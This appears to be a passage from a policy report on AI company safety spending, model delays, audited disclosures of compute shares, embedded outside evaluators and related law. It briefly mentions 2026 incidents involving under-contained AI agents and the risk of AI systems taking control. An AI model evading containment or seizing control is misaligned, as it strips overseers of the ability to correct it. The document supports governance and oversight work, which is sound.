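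Both sides can be right about different amounts of safety spending. The incidents of 2026 suggest that companies were spending less on containing their agents than was in their own interest. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which means that some of its safety decisions cost more than they earned back, at least in the short term.

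### Paying for safety in time

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and align it better with human values, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own staff's use of one.

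A budget shows almost none of this, because the chips and the reassigned staff cost about the same either way. But if the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The company also loses some of its lead. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Anthropic would give up nearly half its lead over a rival three months behind.

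However, the final delay may be shorter than the initial one, because chips that a company adds during a pause are available when research resumes. In Gan's model, a company that stopped all capability research for the first six weeks would reach the end of the takeoff period only about two weeks late, because its compute keeps doubling every six months. Anthropic's delay might set it back even less, since some of its research continued, or more, if its rivals use the time to win customers who don't come back.

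Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the company's capabilities help develop its successors. Researchers would examine the model during that time. IANS reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

The total delay from waiting periods grows with the number of model generations. If a company produced a new model every 60 days and had to wait 14 days before starting work on the next, it would produce five generations a year instead of about six. A 60-day wait would reduce that to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The reduction would be smaller if people or older models could do useful work on the next model during the wait. That becomes less likely as AI systems take over more of the research, so the same two-week wait will slow the company more.

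## Proposals for comparable and audited reports of compute use

A minimum share for safety research, or a cap on capability research, works only if somebody outside the company can measure those shares. Honest companies could still publish figures that nobody can compare, because each would choose its own counting rules. The proposals of late 2026 therefore include common rules and an auditor to check the figures.

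### What two reports must share

Two reports are comparable only if they use the same rule for whose chips count. For example, SpaceXAI rents capacity to Anthropic, and if both companies list those chips, an industry total includes them twice. A workable rule is that the company whose jobs run on a chip reports it, regardless of who owns it. The reports must also cover periods of the same length, long enough that one large training run doesn't dominate the figures.

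Chip-hours are a poor common unit when companies use different chips. Nvidia's H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100, but only about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate text. An H100 hour might therefore count as 3.2 A100 hours if chips are weighted by peak speed, or 1.7 if they are weighted by memory bandwidth. Both ratios are defensible, but two companies' reports have to use the same one to be comparable.

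Reports also need to define idle capacity. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, separates availability (how often the hardware is healthy and ready) from occupancy (how much of that available time the chips have work). If chips are available 95 percent of the time and occupied for 90 percent of that, they work 85.5 percent of all hours. A company that counts every unused hour would report 14.5 percent as idle, while one that counts only the available hours would report 10 percent.

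Finally, the reports need the same rule for allocating compute used in work that serves both safety and capability. The following example shows how much these choices matter together. An invented company uses older and newer chips for research, and a newer chip does the work of three older ones.

| Research compute, millions of chip-hours | Older chips | Newer chips | Total in older-chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|
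| Safety only | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Safety and capability together | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Capability only | 12 | 28 | 96 |
| Idle | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Under generous rules, the company adds up unweighted chip-hours, counts all the shared work as safety and leaves idle chips out of the total. Under strict rules, it weights the chip-hours, counts the shared work as capability and includes idle chips. The middle rows of the next table change one rule at a time.

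| Rules | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| Generous, but with weighted chips | 14 ÷ 110 | 12.7% |
| Weighted chips, shared work counted as capability | 9 ÷ 110 | 8.2% |
| Strict | 9 ÷ 125 | 7.2% |

Chip weighting makes the largest difference here because the safety researchers mostly use older chips. A rival that reported 10 percent under the strict rules would give safety a larger share than this company does, even if this company advertised 20 percent.

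### From job logs to a published total

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", reports of compute use that would follow common rules and be audited. The purpose of the method is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

In the first step, each company logs every job that uses its compute. Each entry lists the chip-hours, chip type and time window, plus other data that depends on the kind of job.

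| Kind of job | Who is responsible | Further data |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, jobs and agents it started, the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's login or access key | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal usage | Access key | Model, amount of text, transcript, research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, amount of text, transcript, the jobs it watches |

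The log omits the transcript when the company has agreed not to keep the text, as it has with some customers. The links between jobs matter because agents now launch other jobs on their own. An auditor who finds an unexplained training run can use the links to trace it to the agent, and often the person, behind it.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration of such a log, one research entry records 96,000 chip-hours for a training script and a dataset of web text. Another records 12,400 for an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement learning environments. The second entry is hard to classify from the log alone, because researchers could use the same test to look for dangers or to learn how to improve the model.

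The second step turns the log into totals. The company converts its chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capability work and other work. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Some chips also wait inside a running job, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and the definition doesn't settle whether they count as idle.

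The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Besides the shares, Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to explain the method, the chip-conversion ratios, the likely error rate and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. It should also describe about 30 projects that the company classified as non-capability work. The company draws these projects at random, with probability proportional to their compute. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

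A sample of 30 is good at exposing large errors. If companies mislabelled 10 percent of the compute in this category, the chance that the sample includes some of it is:

1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent

If they mislabelled 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and the sample can't reveal jobs missing from the log.

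### The line around capability research

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal usage that supports any of these. They exclude research only if its effect on capability is minimal.

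This is stricter than the rule Anthropic used for its 6 percent figure, which may have counted a project as safety even if it was only mostly safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that the line is hard to define precisely, but they think its exact position matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to make large advances in capability.

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability work. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress considerably, the restriction should still have that effect when companies adjust or rename their activities, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They note that a much simpler definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower one because companies could then use the exempt compute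 to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

If the line proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. That would make a cap easier to enforce, but without the safety exemption the report would no longer include any figure for safety research. Even with the exemption, "non-capability research" is a poor proxy for the share of compute used for safety, because it leaves out safety work that also makes models more capable and can include product work unrelated to safety.

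### Capability research at 66 and at 20 percent

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two invented disclosures, one without pacing and one with it.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
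| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The headline figures of 66 and 20 percent are the sums of the top two rows. The 1 percent is inferred from the headline figure. Dean and Larsen add customer use to the capability total when a company trains on the exchanges, or on paraphrases of them, because that use also improves the next model.

Pacing frees 46 percentage points of compute in this example. Customers get 32 of them, and non-capability research and the classifiers get 7 each, so each of these uses grows about 2.7-fold. Non-capability work rises from 6 to 37 percent of research compute. About 70 percent of the freed compute goes to customers, but someone who saw only the increase in the research share might think most of it went to safety.

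The percentages also don't show total compute. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the share it uses for capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent, then ten months later that research will be using as much compute as it did before the drop. A disclosure should therefore give the total, or at least an index of how fast it is growing.

Dean and Larsen give a rough estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems very rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. At the same doubling rate, a fall from 66 to 15 percent sets capability compute back by a similar amount, about 13 months. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable policy.

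### How far an audit could be trusted

Dean and Larsen judge that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. When a report has no consequences, a company gains little beyond publicity by mislabelling a job. Under a cap on compute for capability work, each chip-hour of that work that a company reports under another category lets it spend one more on its next model. A company that suspects its rivals of cheating also has more reason to cheat.

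Such errors can occur without anyone lying, because a team that needs chips will describe its project in the way most likely to get them, and its managers may not question the description. Dean and Larsen also consider deliberate deception by executives, and schemes that staff hide from their leaders. They want companies to report where false statements carry penalties, starting with documents required by California law and moving to financial disclosures or a specific regulation. The threat of liability would give chief executives and boards a reason to check the figures themselves.

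Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. They designed the method, and their estimate rests on their own argument about how well the measures would work, not on the measured error of an audit at a real company. A trial with deliberately mislabelled jobs would be better evidence.

If the 6 percent means six percentage points of all compute, it could not hide the difference between the two example disclosures, but it would matter a good deal near a cap. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the limit. If progress rises with the square root of capability compute, as Gan also assumes, that company would advance about 18 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow.

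Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the auditor two tasks, which are to confirm that the compute it can see is divided as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. The auditor can do part of this with arithmetic. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks, so if it reports 7 percent as idle, its log should account for about 31.2 million. If the log is a million hours short, the company has to explain where 3 percent of its capacity went. This comparison can't find chips the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor also needs a reliable inventory.

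Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI depends on such an audit, including plans that don't mention compute. To enforce a waiting period before a company uses its new model internally, for example, an inspector must know that none of the company's chips are running it. Otherwise the company could run the model on chips that the inspector can't see.

Chips might one day prove how a company used them without exposing the details of its training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools for verifying an international treaty aren't ready to deploy. The survey's author is a self-described non-expert who wrote parts of it with AI. For now, audits of single companies will have to rely on records, site visits and interviews, so it matters who the auditors are and what they may see.

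### Evaluators placed inside companies

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but for another organisation. With access like an employee's, they could open a sample of jobs in the compute log, read the code, ask the researchers what each job was for and compare the answers with the jobs' labels. They could also recalculate a published share of compute from the original records.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations that followed were mostly about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over this on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all of its discussions,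 and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what they cover.

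Evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Excluding architecture would do little harm to a compute audit, since an experiment on a new architecture is plainly capability research and an auditor could count it without seeing the design. Excluding customer data is more of a problem, because evaluators couldn't read customers' conversations to check whether Anthropic trains on them.

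Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and models at different stages of training, and can talk to the researchers responsible. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies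 signed in September.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, so its assessment will run into 2027. Its staff can't publish what they learn in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A similar condition would hamper a compute audit, since auditors can often learn the purpose of a computing job only by talking to the person who launched it.

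None of this is yet an audit of how either company divides its compute. OpenAI says the initial assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor its published measurements, including the 6 percent for safety. But it announced METR's access three months after the week that figure covers. METR could repeat the calculation if Anthropic has kept the records.

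Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. He is probably right about a review of everything the company does. A compute share is easier to check, since auditors can sample it. To estimate a share of about 6 percent with a standard error of one percentage point, they would need:

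0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 0.01² = 564 randomly chosen chip-hours

If checking the job behind each sampled hour took an hour, six people would finish in about two and a half weeks, or sooner if many of the sampled hours belonged to the same large training run.

A harder problem is that companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for its work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own money.

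In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors with the way credit ratings worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to rate their packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. A regulator could weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient by assigning them to companies and paying them from a fee that all the companies share.

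### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU do not require AI companies to disclose how they divide compute or spending among purposes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover safety frameworks, reports on models, risks from internal use and incidents. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, as essentially a federal version of the same approach. A company could voluntarily add its compute shares to the safety framework it publishes in California, as Dean and Larsen recommend.

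The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used to train each model and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. Each record covers the training of one model, so officials couldn't use it to work out how much of a company's compute went to safety, serving customers or failed experiments.

It is less certain whether Illinois requires this disclosure. Dean and Larsen call for a regulation that directly requires it, which suggests that no such regulation existed there or anywhere else by mid-November 2026.

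Fist and colleagues recommend that leading AI companies publish information about how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can model the trends. The recommendation isn't binding. Compute shares by purpose would fit well in such a report.

### Trade secrets, cost and distorted incentives

The companies' main objection is that audits could reveal trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists training details and computing power among the information that Anthropic considers commercially secret. Rivals might also learn from a disclosure every two weeks when a large training run had begun. For example, a run that takes 40 percent of a company's compute for six weeks will show up in three reports in a row.

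Companies can limit what they reveal by publishing percentages and letting only the auditor see individual jobs. They could also publish each two-week report three months late, which would keep the detail but make it much less useful to competitors. To stop evaluators from carrying secrets between companies, METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

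Some conflict between verification and secrecy will remain. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would have provided reassurance but also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Governments would face a similar political choice about how much error to accept in a compute report.

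Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Six evaluators and 20 engineers to maintain the log, at $330,000 each, would cost about $8.6 million a year. That is about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in nine months, and the same system would cost about 4.5 percent of its annual research compute spending at that rate. A rule could exempt smaller developers or ask them for a simpler report.

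Compute reports could also distort what companies work on. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a project that mainly improves safety but also makes a model somewhat more capable counts towards the capability cap, so it has to compete with capability research for chips. A company might drop it in favour of pure capability research, or replace it with a less useful safety project that is exempt. Westover and Sheffield knowingly accept such errors. Auditors could watch for the problem by reporting safety work with capability benefits on a separate line, even if it still counted towards the cap.

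A final objection is that compute is an input, and people care about results. Lifland argues that inputs should be measured because governments need to restrict them when a company fails to meet a safety requirement, and can't enforce a restriction they can't verify.

Lifland also argues that delaying large training runs is not enough if smaller experiments continue, because software improvements would accumulate. These could cause a sudden jump in capability when the next large run went ahead, or someone could steal them first. Information on how much compute goes to experiments would help a regulator anticipate such a jump, but it wouldn't show how capable the resulting models are. He therefore considers capability tests highly desirable under every pacing proposal, and necessary for some.
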